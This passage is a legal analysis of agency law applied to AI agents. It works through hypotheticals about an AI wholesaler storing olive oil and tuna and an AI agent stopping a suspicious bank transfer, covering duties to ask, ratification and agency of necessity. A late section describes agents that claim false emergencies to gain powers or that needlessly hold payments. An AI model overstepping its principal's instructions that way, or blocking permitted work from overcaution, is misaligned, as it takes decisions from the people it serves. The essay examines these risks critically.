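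Lord Leggatt did not decide whether this was the right test, but he pointed out that it applies only if the agent knows something that the principal doesn't. If the police tell a bank that a customer has fallen for a fraud, the bank may have to tell the customer and check before paying. Barclays had no such information when it made the payments Mrs Philipp complained of. She knew the sums and the destination as well as the bank did. The oil case is different because the AI system has read the insolvency notice and the producer may not know about the insolvency.

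One of Mrs Philipp's claims survived, and it involved the closest thing in the case to a situation she had not addressed. On March 27, 2018 she told Barclays that she had been the victim of a fraud, but the bank did not try to recover the money until about May 31. She did not claim that she had expressly told it to try. Lord Leggatt thought it arguable that the staff should have sought her instructions, "which would surely have been given". He doubted that they would have recovered anything at that stage, but he allowed the claim to proceed.

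The bank had to ask the customer whether to try to get the money back, even though her report of the fraud made her wishes plain. Her only instructions were to send the money, and trying to get it back would have reversed them. The bank could have got the new instruction it needed by asking her a short question.

### No duty without notice

In each of these cases, an agent has to ask only because of something it knows. Bergson (2026) argues in *Tacking fraud* that English law imposes a duty to investigate only when particular facts trigger it, rather than a general duty that applies whatever a bank knows. In *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), for example, the Court of Appeal refused to hold that everyone who deals with an agent must first inquire about the agent's authority. They have to do so only if they have reason to believe the agent lacks it.

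Courts have tried to define how much an agent or a bank must know before it has to make inquiries. In *Papadimitriou v Crédit Agricole* (2015), the Privy Council said that a bank receiving money must inquire if there is a "serious possibility" that the money belongs to a victim of fraud. Fraud need not be probable, but a mere possibility isn't enough. Lord Sumption added that the duty arises only if the bank actually knows of something that calls for inquiry, or would know of it if it reasonably understood the information it had.

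Bergson considers an objection to this distinction: everyone may have a general duty to make reasonable inquiries, with or without a trigger, because courts decide whether a bank was on inquiry by considering what inquiries a reasonable person would have made. Bergson replies that judges have repeatedly treated an honest bank with no grounds for suspicion as having nothing to investigate. That is a fair account of the cases, but it doesn't make the line any easier to draw.

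Most of these decisions concern fraud, but the principle also applies to gaps in instructions. If the insolvency notice had gone only to the producer, the wholesaler could not have been at fault for failing to ask for instructions. If the notice had sat unopened in the wholesaler's inbox for a week, it would have had a much weaker excuse, because a firm that handles other people's goods should read its mail.

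If only actual knowledge counted, agents would benefit from being unobservant. A program that did nothing but check every hour whether the chain had paid would keep the oil cool indefinitely, following both of the producer's instructions and never finding anything to ask about. The wholesaler could not reasonably rely on the program's failure to notice the problem, because a reasonable person in the wholesaler's position would have noticed that the money was not coming.

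### Importance and feasibility

An agent who notices a gap in its instructions does not always have to ask about it, since some gaps are trivial and some principals are out of reach. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under the official comment to rule 1.4, whether a lawyer must consult the client before acting depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to consult. In the middle of a trial, a lawyer may have to decide something at once and must tell the client afterward.

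The comment lists sensible considerations but doesn't rank them, so it gives little help to a lawyer who has an important decision to make and a client who is hard to reach. Several civil codes avoid some of this weighing by requiring the agent to take steps in a set order.

### Notify, then wait

LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another* (2021) sets out the German rules in English. Under section 665 of the German Civil Code, an agent may depart from its instructions if it may assume that the principal, knowing the facts, would approve. But it must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, "unless postponement entails danger". Section 665 covers unpaid agents, and section 675 extends it to most paid ones.

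So a correct guess about the principal's wishes is not enough in Germany. Kent, the housekeeper who bought chicken instead of soup meat, was probably right about what his employer wanted. If section 665 applied to him, he should have told her his plan and waited for her reply, unless waiting was dangerous. The Restatement does not always require an agent to take those steps, so Kent's reasonable belief would have been enough.

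The German sequence also applies to the boards that manage associations, because section 27 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002) extends the rules on mandate to them, with suitable changes.

Swiss law is stricter about when an agent may act without asking. Article 397 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911) lets an agent depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent it from getting permission and it "may safely assume" that the principal would have agreed. An agent that could have telephoned has no excuse, however sure it was of the answer, and one that couldn't must have had more than hope that the principal would agree. "Safely" sets a high standard, which an agent that guesses right about three times in four would probably not meet.

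Article 396 of the same code also lists acts for which an agent always needs special authority, including settling a dispute, agreeing to arbitration, selling land and making gifts. An agent with only a general mandate must therefore ask the principal before doing any of them.

Article 922 of the Chinese Civil Code similarly requires an agent to follow the principal's instructions and to get the principal's consent to change them. If an emergency makes the principal hard to contact, the agent must deal with the matter properly and report promptly afterward.

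These three provisions cover departures from instructions, but an agent in an unaddressed situation may have no instruction to depart from. In practice, a decision about something new often departs from an existing instruction too. The producer told the wholesaler to release the oil to the chain, so selling it to another retailer departs from that instruction. Where no instruction bears on the question, the codes apply only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable because in both cases the agent has facts that the principal hasn't yet considered.

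### A procedure from the DCFR

*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (2009), usually known as the Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR), deals directly with gaps in an agent's instructions. Legal scholars in the Study Group on a European Civil Code and the Acquis Group wrote this model code, partly as a draft for a political text that the European Commission wanted. No legislature approved it, so it isn't binding, but its rules on mandate are unusually complete and cover what happens if the principal never answers a request for instructions.

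Put in the order in which an agent would need them, the rules come to this:

1. Look for an answer in the mandate, which means the original instructions and anything the principal has added since. If there is one, follow it. Warn the principal first if following it would defeat the purpose of the mandate, harm the principal's interests, or cost much more or take much longer than agreed.
2. If the agent doesn't know enough about the principal's interests to do its job properly, ask for information.
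3. If the agent learns something that requires the principal to make a decision, ask for a direction.
4. If the agent has to act before it can reach the principal, or before the answer comes, act on the "expectations, preferences and priorities" that the principal might reasonably have, judging by everything the agent has gathered.
5. If there is time, wait for the answer and follow it.
6. If the principal fails to answer, either use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, such as withholding performance, or act on the principal's likely preferences as in step 4.
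7. Report what happened and account for any money.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A request for information is about something the principal already knows, such as whether it needs cash this month, while a request for a direction asks the principal to decide. Asking for information can sometimes spare the agent from having to ask for a direction. If the producer had replied on Monday that it badly needed cash, the AI system might not have needed to ask much on Tuesday.

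The sixth step depends on the principal's duty under article IV.D.–2:101 to answer requests for information that the agent needs, and to give a direction when the agent properly asks for one. A principal who ignores such a request is therefore in breach. If the agent then acts on the principal's likely preferences, it can also claim a proportionate adjustment to its price and to the time allowed for concluding the deal. This seems fair, because the agent has had to work out what the principal would want.

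The procedure has two weak points. The DCFR does not fix how long a principal may stay silent before this counts as a failure to answer. An hour might be long enough if the principal is a currency trader, but a farmer at harvest time might need more than a week. The third step is also somewhat circular. An agent must ask when it learns something that "requires the principal to make a decision", but to apply this it must already know which decisions belong to the principal. It has to work that out from its instructions and past dealings.

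Article IV.D.–3:201 sets a separate rule for acts outside the mandate. An agent may still do such an act if it has reasonable grounds for doing so on the principal's behalf, has no reasonable opportunity to find out what the principal wants, and neither knows nor should know that the act is against the principal's wishes. The act then counts as authorized between agent and principal.

### The olive oil again

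The AI system reads the insolvency notice at eight in the morning. It searches its records and finds that none of this producer's buyers has become insolvent before, so the first step gives no answer. Setting prices is the producer's decision, so the system moves to the third step and must ask for a direction.

A useful message would include the facts the producer needs to decide: the chain is insolvent and has not paid, all 400 cases are still in the warehouse, and another retailer will pay $27 a case, or $10,800 in total, if it hears back by the end of the day. It would also include the question of whether the wholesaler should sell, hold the oil, or look for a better offer. The system should ask the retailer for more time, and phone the producer if it doesn't reply to the email.

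If the producer writes back "Sell" at two o'clock, the wholesaler then has actual authority to accept the offer. If the producer writes "Hold", the wholesaler keeps the oil, however good it thinks the offer is. If the producer writes, "Let the chain have it and they can pay me later," the system should warn the producer that an insolvent chain may never pay. The wholesaler has to follow that direction unless the producer promptly withdraws it after the warning.

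The hardest case is when the producer has not replied and the retailer's offer is about to lapse. The fourth step applies only if the system needs to act, which is doubtful here because olive oil keeps for months in a cool warehouse. The producer would lose the offer, and perhaps some money, but would still have the oil. A load of fresh fish could spoil during the wait, so that case belongs with emergencies.

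Selling may not count as performing the mandate, since the producer asked the wholesaler only to store the oil and release it to the chain. If it doesn't, the sale has to meet the three conditions in article 3:201. The wholesaler can show that it had reasonable grounds, because $27 is a decent offer, and that it had no reasonable opportunity to learn the producer's wishes, because it tried all day to reach the producer. The third condition is harder to meet, because the producer's habit of setting its own prices is fairly strong evidence that it would not want the wholesaler to set this one. On these facts the AI system should let the offer go, keep the oil and keep trying to reach the producer.

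But if the producer had mentioned last week that it would accept almost any price to avoid holding stock, a sale at $27 would probably satisfy all three conditions.

The German and Swiss rules would probably produce the same result. Under German law, the wholesaler could argue that losing the offer was a "danger", but the argument is weak because only one offer lapsed and the goods keep well. Under Swiss law, the wholesaler could show that it had no way to get permission in time, but it could not safely assume that the producer would have agreed.

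| Rules | When the agent must ask | When it may act without an answer | If it should have asked and didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| English cases | It can see that an instruction is unclear, or has reason to doubt that the principal authorized it | There is no time | Breach of the duty of care; a bank also can't charge the customer's account |
| ABA Model Rule 1.4, comment | The action is important enough and consultation is feasible | The decision can't wait; the lawyer must report afterward | Possible professional discipline |
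| German Civil Code § 665 | Before departing from an instruction, even if the principal would approve | Delay would be dangerous | General contract law applies |
| Swiss Code of Obligations art. 397 | Before departing from an instruction | It can't get permission and may safely assume it | The agent must make good any loss |
| Chinese Civil Code art. 922 | Before changing an instruction | An emergency makes contact difficult; the agent must report promptly | Other articles of the code apply |
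| DCFR arts. IV.D.–3:201 and 4:102 to 4:104 | New information requires the principal to decide | It must act before the answer comes, or the principal fails to answer | The agent is liable for going beyond its mandate, unless art. 3:201 covers the act or the principal ratifies it |

The regimes differ most over an agent who has good reason to be confident of what the principal wants and could ask but doesn't. Under German and Swiss law, that agent is in the wrong if it departs from an instruction. Under the Restatement, it may well have had authority, although its belief will look less reasonable the easier it was to check.

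### Obeying, informing and asking

The duty to ask is easily confused with two separate duties in the Restatement. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.11 requires it to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work, unless it owes someone else a stronger duty to keep them confidential.

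An agent obeys when the principal has already decided, and asking a question at that point can do harm. *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* describes a New Zealand case in which a bank refused to make a payment because it reasonably believed it would be helping someone commit a breach of trust. There turned out to be no evidence of any wrongdoing, and the bank had no defense when the customer sued. A bank that delayed every clear order to ask "Are you sure?" would run a similar risk.

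An agent can often keep working while it informs its principal of facts, but when it asks, it hands over a decision and normally has to stop until the principal decides. Estate agents show the difference. Reynolds and Tan (2018) point out in *Agency Reasoning* that an estate agent usually has no power to sell the client's house. The agent therefore rarely has to choose between selling and asking, but still may not suppress an offer.

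How much information an agent must pass on can depend on its line of business. Reynolds and Tan compare two cases involving estate agents. In New Zealand, an agent was liable for failing to tell a seller that a prospective buyer was in the business of renovating and reselling houses. In Bermuda, an agent did not have to tell a seller that the businessman Ross Perot, who had just bought a house nearby, was interested in buying more. The court in the Bermuda case reasoned that estate agents act for many sellers at once and must be free to do so. A wholesaler that stores oil for a dozen producers could make the same argument for not telling one producer about the others' sales.

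In the oil case, the wholesaler must both inform the producer and ask for instructions. It should report the insolvency immediately, even if it has no question to ask, because the producer may be counting on the chain's money. A message that read "The chain has failed and we have sold your oil to someone else for $27" would fully inform the producer, but the wholesaler would still be in breach because the producer had no chance to decide.

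### What an agent risks by not asking

Suppose the AI system sells the oil at $27 without asking, while the producer has a buyer waiting at $32. Whether the producer has to honor the sale depends on apparent authority, which is the power an agent seems to outsiders to have because of how the principal has presented it. The second retailer may know that the wholesaler has sold oil for this producer before, and may have no reason to suspect that the producer set the prices. If the retailer reasonably believes that the wholesaler had authority to make the sale, the producer has to honor it.

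Weiss had called Bonas "our representative" in one letter and "our Madras house" in another, and Bonas wrote on paper headed with the name of Weiss's firm. The court in *Majeed v. Weiss et al* thought a reasonable businessman would have believed Bonas.

The producer can then claim its loss, here $2,000, from the wholesaler. Reynolds and Tan note that an agent is normally liable only for failing to take due care, but is strictly liable if it knowingly exceeds its authority. An agent that sees a gap in its instructions, knows that the decision isn't its own and acts anyway therefore can't defend itself by showing that it took care.

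If the retailer had no good reason to believe the wholesaler had authority, the producer can refuse to deliver. An agent that claims authority it doesn't have may also have to compensate the outsider who relied on the claim. Chief Justice Bertram remarked that Bonas would have been liable for this if the seller had sued him.

If the principal would have said yes, an agent that failed to ask has done wrong but caused no loss, and a claim for damages will usually recover nothing. Banks are in a worse position. Lord Leggatt held that a bank which is put on inquiry and pays without checking can't charge the payment to the customer's account if the customer had not authorized it. The customer can get the money back without proving that a question would have exposed the fraud. An agent may also be unable to recover its expenses. Section 670 of the German code covers only those the agent could reasonably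 consider necessary, and LawEuro's translation contains no exception for agents who meant well.

### What ratification cures

When the producer hears of the sale, it may decide that $27 is fine. If it approves, it ratifies the sale, and the law then treats the wholesaler as having had authority from the start. The contract therefore binds both the producer and the retailer.

A principal can ratify an agent's act without meaning to. When Bonas reported that the seller would not cancel, Weiss appears to have sent no protest. By July, 48 tons of the oil were on their way from Calcutta to London, where Weiss took delivery and accounted for them at the contract price. He maintained that there was no contract, but the court held that he had ratified it. It relied on an old case in which an agent abroad had paid more for hemp than his principal allowed. The principal objected, but then reshipped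 and disposed of some of the hemp, and had to pay for the whole purchase.

Ratification does not disturb rights that other people have acquired in the meantime. In an English case from 1807, a commodore had appointed a captain without permission. Having a captain under him entitled a commodore to a larger share of the value of captured ships. The court held that any later approval by the Crown could not increase his share of ships already taken, because the shares already belonged to others.

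Ratification does not always excuse the agent either. Under article IV.D.–3:202 of the DCFR, it frees the agent from liability unless the principal gives notice, without undue delay, that it reserves its remedies. This exception matters because a principal may have poor reasons for approving. The producer might keep to the sale to avoid a quarrel with a retailer it hopes to supply next year, but still want its $2,000 from the wholesaler.

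Repeated ratification can also change what the agent may do next, because each approval becomes part of their past dealings. If the wholesaler sells without asking five times, and the producer approves each sale without comment, the wholesaler can fairly conclude on the sixth that the producer is happy for it to set prices. A producer that wants to keep control of prices should object when the wholesaler sells without asking, even if it likes the price.

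## Emergencies, when there is no time to ask

Olive oil keeps for months, so the wholesaler's AI system can let an offer lapse while it waits for the producer to answer. Suppose the wholesaler is instead storing two tonnes of fresh tuna, which an exporter has sold for $24,000, and the buyer becomes insolvent on a Friday evening. The fish will be nearly worthless by Monday. If nobody at the exporter answers the phone all weekend, an agent that keeps waiting for instructions will leave its principal with that loss.

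Under the English doctrine of agency of necessity, the law gives someone authority to act in an emergency when they can't get the owner's or principal's instructions. Judges developed it largely for the masters of merchant ships. As Vollans explains in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, a master in a foreign port might need money for unexpected expenses and have no quick way to reach the owners. The doctrine let him pledge the ship or sell cargo so that the voyage could continue.

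### The four conditions

In May 1986 the Choko Star ran aground in the River Parana in Argentina with a cargo of soya beans and sunseeds for Italy. The master signed a standard contract with a firm of professional salvors on behalf of both the shipowner and the cargo owners. The salvors refloated the ship, but the cargo owners objected to the contract, saying the master should have hired local tugs instead of a European firm that had no men or equipment in Argentina.

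The dispute reached the Court of Appeal as *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990). Both sides agreed that a master can bind the owners of the cargo if four conditions hold, which Lord Justice Slade set out:

1. It is necessary to get salvage help.
2. The master can't practicably contact the cargo owners or get instructions from them.
3. The master or shipowner acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
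4. It is reasonable to enter into the particular contract.

The salvors argued for a much wider rule, under which a master could sign any reasonable salvage contract for the cargo owners without asking them, even if he had ample time and their representative was on board. The court rejected this rule. Lord Justice Parker imagined two cargo owners whom the master could easily have contacted, and who both knew of experienced local salvors with good terms. He thought neither owner would have said that the master need not ask.

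The court was strict partly because the cargo owners had never chosen the master as their agent. Their contract for carrying the goods was with the shipowner, and an old judgment the court quoted calls the master their "involuntary agent". The tuna exporter did choose the wholesaler, but only to store the fish and hand it over, so the wholesaler has hardly more authority to sell the tuna than the master had to sign on the cargo owners' behalf.

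### A horse, some tomatoes and some furs

Three older cases, each with a different fault, show how much work the conditions do.

In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), Mr Swaffield sent his horse by rail to the station at Sandy. It arrived late at night, and nobody was there to meet it, so the railway company put it in a livery stable. Mr Swaffield did not collect it the next morning, and he would give instructions only if the company accepted responsibility for storing the horse and delivering it to him. After four months the company delivered the horse to his farm and successfully sued him for the stable's charges.

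Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency* (2021), an Australian textbook, presents this as a model case of agency of necessity. It says the doctrine applies only when contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and that the railway company met this test. That is hard to accept, because the company was in touch with the owner, Mr Swaffield, who was being obstinate. Lord Sumption's explanation in the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) is more convincing. He thought the case involved "no emergency and no agency". The company could charge Mr Swaffield for looking after the horse because it still had the horse, and a duty to care for it, after its contract to carry it had ended.

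In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company had agreed to carry tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather held up the ship, and then a railway strike delayed the unloading at Weymouth. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad, and the company sold them all locally without contacting the owner. Although the emergency was real, the Court of Appeal made the company pay damages because it could have asked the owner first. The company may well have been right that the tomatoes would not survive the trip, but the owner might have found a lorry or a better buyer.

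In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), a London firm could not ask its customer for instructions. It had sold furs to a Romanian merchant during the First World War, but the German occupation of Romania then cut off contact between them, and the firm resold the furs to other people. Mr Justice McCardie held that it had no authority to do so. Furs keep well in storage, so there was no need to sell them, and he found that the firm had not acted in good faith. Prices had been rising, which gave the firm an obvious reason of its own to sell the merchant's goods.

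The railway company had an emergency but could have asked about it, while the fur sellers couldn't ask but had no emergency. If the goods are safe, an agent that can't reach its principal should usually keep them safe and keep trying. The agent may feel free to decide instead, because people tend to confuse being unable to ask with having an emergency.

Selling the tuna would probably meet all four conditions by Saturday afternoon. The fish is spoiling, the wholesaler has called every number it has for the exporter, and a restaurant supplier has offered $15,000. But the wholesaler should first find out whether a nearby plant could freeze the fish. If freezing costs $600 and the frozen tuna would still fetch about $15,000, a sale isn't necessary, and the exporter can decide on Monday what to do.

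### The wheat in Manila

In January 1975 the Winson, a ship carrying wheat to India, ran onto a reef in the South China Sea. Professional salvors unloaded 15,429 tonnes of the wheat and brought it to Manila. They had no storage there and the wheat would have deteriorated quickly in the open, so they put some of it in another ship and the rest in a warehouse. The wheat's owner, the Food Corporation of India, knew about the storage throughout and asked for nothing. It later refused to pay $110,982 of the cost.

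In *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the Food Corporation argued, among other things, that the salvors could not have been its agents of necessity because nobody had been out of contact. The House of Lords held that it had to pay anyway. Lord Diplock said that lawyers had been using "agent of necessity" in two senses. In the strict sense, it means someone who can make a contract between the owner and an outsider, so that each can sue the other. In the looser sense, it means someone who spends their own money to preserve another person's goods and wants to be repaid.

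Lord Diplock wanted to keep the phrase "agent of necessity" for someone who claims authority to bind the owner to a contract. Such an agent may have to show that it couldn't communicate with the owner. People who look after someone else's goods and want only their expenses don't have to show this. It is enough that the owner knew of the situation and gave no instructions. The salvors had made the storage contracts in their own names, so they were claiming expenses and did not need authority to bind the Food Corporation.

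In an earlier case, the Argos reached Le Havre with a cargo of petroleum late in the Franco-Prussian War, when the port was full of munitions and the authorities had banned the landing of anything flammable. Nobody came to collect the petroleum. The master waited for as long as the port allowed and then carried it back to London, and the shippers had to pay for the return voyage. The judges spoke of the master's agency, but Lord Sumption pointed out that the master had not tried to bind the shippers to a contract with anyone else. He had no other reasonable way to look after their goods.

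This gives a fairly clear answer for cases where a principal receives the question but doesn't reply. If the olive oil producer reads the wholesaler's messages and ignores them, the wholesaler can keep storing the oil and charge a reasonable amount for storage. The wholesaler can't sell the oil as the producer's agent of necessity just because the producer is silent, since a sale would end the producer's choice, which storage leaves open.

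### American rules

Vollans notes that other legal systems have dealt with emergencies simply by extending the agent's implied authority. American law takes this approach, and Section 47 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) was devoted to emergencies. According to *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a chapter of a business law textbook, the American rule is that if something unforeseen happens and it is impracticable to find out what the principal wants, the agent may do what is "reasonably necessary in order to prevent substantial loss".

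The textbook illustrates this with a dispute about champagne. The French producer of Mumm had a contract with its importer for the eastern United States, which required the importer to report any infringement of the producer's trademarks it noticed, recommend what to do and leave the decision to the producer. An American winemaker then began selling champagne with a diagonal red stripe on the label very much like Mumm's. Germany had occupied France by then, and the importer could not reach the producer. In 1943 a federal district court allowed the importer to sue in the producer's name, because the suit was essential to preserving the producer's property.

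The case is a weaker authority for the emergency rule than the textbook suggests. On appeal, in *G. H. Mumm Champagne v. Eastern Wine Corp* (1944), Judge Learned Hand reached the same result by interpreting the contract. He was willing to assume that the contract had created no agency. He reasoned that the companies had meant somebody to protect the trademark and, since the war had ruled out their chosen method, would have wanted "the nearest equivalent". He also called the question "rather barren", because the importer could get the same injunction by suing on its own behalf.

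Hand's reasoning helps an agent only if the principal has left good evidence of what it wanted to protect. The contract made the producer's wishes about infringement unusually clear. The tuna exporter has probably never written anything about insolvent buyers, so the wholesaler would do better to rely on the emergency rule.

The old rule allowed an agent to act in an emergency only when communicating with the principal was impracticable. The Restatement (Third) has no separate section on emergencies, so the agent must meet the American Law Institute's ordinary test of reasonable belief about what the principal wishes, in which the ease of asking is one consideration among several. The results are probably much the same, since an agent that could easily have called will struggle to show that its belief was reasonable.

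Since 1872, section 2320 of the California Civil Code, *Power to disobey instructions*, has let an agent disobey instructions when this is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and "there is not time to communicate with the principal". Montana adopted almost the same words in 1895. The history note in the Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) traces them to the Field Code, a draft civil code from New York.

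This power applies even where the principal has given an instruction, not only where instructions leave a gap. *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, from Story's nineteenth-century treatise on contracts, gives the standard example. A factor (someone who sells goods for others on commission) has orders to sell at a particular price. If the goods are perishable and nobody will pay that price, the factor may sell for less to prevent a greater loss.

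The principal in Story's example presumably never thought about what should happen if the goods began to rot. Suppose instead that the tuna exporter had written, "Never sell below $20,000, even if the fish spoils. I won't have my customers see it at a discount." The exporter has already considered this emergency and decided what to do, so the wholesaler should let the fish spoil, even though most outsiders would think a sale at $15,000 was clearly in the exporter's interest. Read literally, section 2320 might allow the sale, because it refers to the principal's interest, not the principal's wishes. A court could avoid this odd result by counting the exporter's reputation as part of its interest.

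### German rules for acting without a mandate

German law addresses the exporter's wishes directly. Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code, headed *Agency without specific authorisation*, cover anyone who looks after another person's affairs without instructions or any other right to do so. They apply to businesses and to a neighbor who calls a plumber to a flooded house. English law, by contrast, starts from the position that someone who does unrequested work for another can't charge for it. A judge said in 1886, in a passage the UK Supreme Court later quoted, that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

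Under section 677, the person who steps in must act as the principal's interests require, taking into account the principal's "real or presumed will". Like section 665, section 681 requires that person to notify the principal as soon as feasible, then wait for a decision unless waiting is dangerous. Someone who steps in and acts in line with the principal's interest and wishes can recover expenses under section 683.

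Under section 680 of the code, someone trying to ward off danger to the principal is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence. Suppose the wholesaler sells the tuna for $15,000 and overlooks an offer of $16,000 in its inbox. If that was ordinary carelessness, the exporter can't recover the missing $1,000. Holding rescuers liable for every mistake would discourage people from helping. It is less clear that a firm deserves the same leniency if rescuing perishable goods is part of its daily business.

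Section 678 is much stricter than section 680. If stepping in at all goes against the principal's real or presumed will, and the person who stepped in should have realized this, they must pay for any resulting damage even if they were not otherwise at fault. The wholesaler would be liable on this basis if it ignored the exporter's order never to sell at a discount. The principal's contrary wishes are disregarded in only a few cases, such as when a duty that serves the public interest would otherwise not be performed on time. For example, an exporter with a legal duty to clear away rotting fish could not object that it had wanted the fish left in place.

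### Principals who can be reached but not in time

Agency of necessity depends on the agent being unable to ask for instructions, and hardly anyone is out of reach any more. A ship's master who would once have waited weeks for a letter can now call the owners from the bridge. Lord Kingsdown's judgment in *The Hamburg* (1863) seems to support the view that the doctrine is now obsolete. He held that a master becomes the cargo owner's agent only because the owner has no means of expressing its wishes. If the master can communicate with the owner, the necessity "does not arise".

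Vollans, who considers the doctrine in an age of mobile phones and email, thinks the main obstacle is the narrow test courts apply to decide whether the action was necessary, rather than technology. The furs case supports his view, since the sellers couldn't communicate with the buyer and still lost. The tomatoes case fits less well, because the railway company lost for not asking, and mobile phones would make its position even worse.

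Courts have always considered more than whether a message can get through. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), a ship's master in Sweden had pledged the cargo to pay for repairs to the ship. The Privy Council held that a master should normally try to contact the cargo's owners first if he can expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient". The owners were only as far away as England and the repairs took a long time, so he should have written to them. Ten years later, Lord Kingsdown applied the same test and listed facts that would make it plainly wrong not to ask, including a single known owner living nearby, a short delay, a large loan and a cargo that would not spoil.

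The second of Slade's four conditions likewise holds if the master can't practicably communicate with the owners "or" obtain their instructions. A call that reaches the owner's voicemail is communication of a sort, but it produces no instructions. Lord Justice Parker thought that in very many salvage cases the master would have no time to ask "even in modern conditions". The master might not know who owned the cargo, and a general cargo may have many owners, each of whom would have to be found.

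Phones and email deliver a message almost instantly, but they have done much less to shorten the time the principal needs to notice it, understand it and decide. When a letter from Sweden to England took a week, an extra hour of thought in England hardly mattered. For an agent that works in seconds, that hour is nearly all of the delay. Faster communication has removed many of the old emergencies, but faster agents, banks and markets have probably created new ones.

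### Thirty seconds to stop a payment

Suppose the olive oil producer has an AI agent manage its bank account and has told it to let every scheduled payment go out on time. One morning a new transfer of $90,000 appears. It would take almost the whole balance and go to an account the producer has never paid, and whoever set it up logged in from a country where the producer does no business. The bank will send the money in thirty seconds, after which nobody can recall it. The producer usually answers messages within an hour.

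The agent can send the producer a message in well under a second, and it should. But the answer will come far too late to affect the payment. The agent has four other choices:

- It can follow its instructions and let the payment go.
- It can ask the bank to hold the payment for a day, which costs $40.
- It can cancel the payment.
- It can move the producer's whole balance to another bank.

The agent should ask for the hold. If the transfer is theft, the hold saves $90,000. If it's genuine, the producer loses $40 and someone gets paid an hour late. Section 2320 would allow an agent to disobey on these facts, because the hold is clearly in the producer's interest and there is no time to communicate. The agent can act on inconclusive evidence of theft, because English courts have asked what a prudent person would have thought best in the emergency, and a prudent person would pay $40 to find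 out whether the transfer is genuine.

The hold also ends the emergency. The deadline is now a day away and the producer needs only an hour, so the agent has time to ask. It therefore has no authority to cancel the payment or empty the account, even though it was right to disobey an instruction a minute earlier. Putney, in *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, an older American treatise, gives the general rule that the agent's unusual authority "ends with the emergency". If the producer replies at ten to eleven that the money is for a new olive press, the agent should release it.

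Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the bank offered no hold, the agent could probably cancel the payment, since the producer could set it up again. If the payment were $90 to a stationery shop, the possible loss would be too small to justify disobedience. And if the transfer had been in the account since eight o'clock but the agent didn't look at it until ten, the agent would have caused the shortage of time itself, because it could have asked during those two hours. It might still be right to stop the payment.

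Whether a situation is an emergency depends on how soon the harm will happen, not on how fast the agent works. An AI system that can make a thousand decisions a minute may have to wait an hour for a human to reply, but that is an emergency only if the principal's affairs would be harmed during the wait.

An offer with a short deadline is not an emergency either. Suppose a retailer's AI system offers $31 a case for the olive oil and gives the wholesaler thirty seconds to accept. The producer might regret missing a good price, but it would still have its oil. If a short deadline were enough to give an agent authority, anyone could bypass the principal by setting one.

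### Can an agent declare its own emergency?

Emergency powers may worry people who want to keep agents under control. The agent is usually the only one on the spot, so it decides whether there is an emergency, and it gains new powers if it decides there is. A dishonest agent could claim an emergency whenever it wanted those powers, and an honest agent that was easily alarmed might do just as much damage.

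The law's main answer is that a court decides on the evidence whether an emergency existed, whatever the agent says. The fur sellers may have told themselves that the war made a sale unavoidable, but that didn't help their case. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* explains that an agent can't normally create authority by telling outsiders that it has some, because otherwise anybody connected with the principal could do it. In an Ottawa Law Review article on agents who claim to authorize themselves, Studniberg found few such cases and concluded that courts try to protect whichever party is innocent.

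This protection burdens people who deal with the agent. As Vollans points out, an outsider can rely on agency of necessity only if all its conditions hold, and has no means of checking them. The restaurant supplier that buys the tuna can't tell whether the wholesaler tried to call the exporter, so it may refuse to buy, or pay less because of the risk. In the Choko Star case, salvors similarly argued that having to check whether a master had contacted the cargo's owners would make them reluctant to help and might endanger ships. The judges had some sympathy but thought the master could prove necessity in most urgent cases.

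Requiring good faith guards against agents that invent emergencies for profit, but not against honest overreaction. An AI agent that sincerely treats every unusual payment as theft is acting in good faith, and fails only the requirement of real necessity. In German law, a rescuer who acts in good faith can still be liable for gross negligence, and an agent that stopped the producer's payments every day for no good reason would eventually be grossly negligent.

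An agent in an emergency should also take the least action that preserves the principal's position. None of these rules states this separately, but it follows fairly easily from them. A sale isn't necessary if storage would do, as the fur sellers found, and a contract is less likely to be reasonable if a cheaper one was available, which was the cargo owners' complaint about the European salvors. The wholesaler should freeze the tuna before considering a sale, because the exporter can still sell it frozen but can't recover it once it has been eaten.

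Finally, the agent must report promptly. Section 681 of the German code expressly requires this, and elsewhere it is part of the ordinary duty to inform the principal. A report allows the principal to take over, or to ratify in time if the agent turns out to have had no authority. Singapore Law Watch notes that a principal must ratify within a reasonable time, which may be quite short for goods like fruit and vegetables. If the exporter learns of the sale of its tuna three weeks later, it may be too late to ratify it.

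These limits answer the objection well for a ship on a sandbank, where the sums are large and the owners will certainly find out. They work less well for an agent that invokes small emergencies every day. Nobody will go to court over a $40 hold, and a principal that never reads the reports won't notice that most of the holds were pointless. To find out, it would have to review the agent's emergencies as a group and count how many could have waited an hour.

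If the same emergency keeps happening, the principal can also deal with it in advance. Article 6 of the International Convention on Salvage of 1989 gives masters a general authority to sign salvage contracts for the cargo on board. Both Parker and Slade thought such a rule might improve English law but declined to create it themselves, and Parliament later gave the Convention the force of law. The olive oil producer could similarly tell its AI agent to hold any payment over $5,000 to a new account until the producer confirms it. The agent would then hold the $90,000 on instruction, without having to decide whether there was an emergency.

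## What asking costs, and when it is worth it

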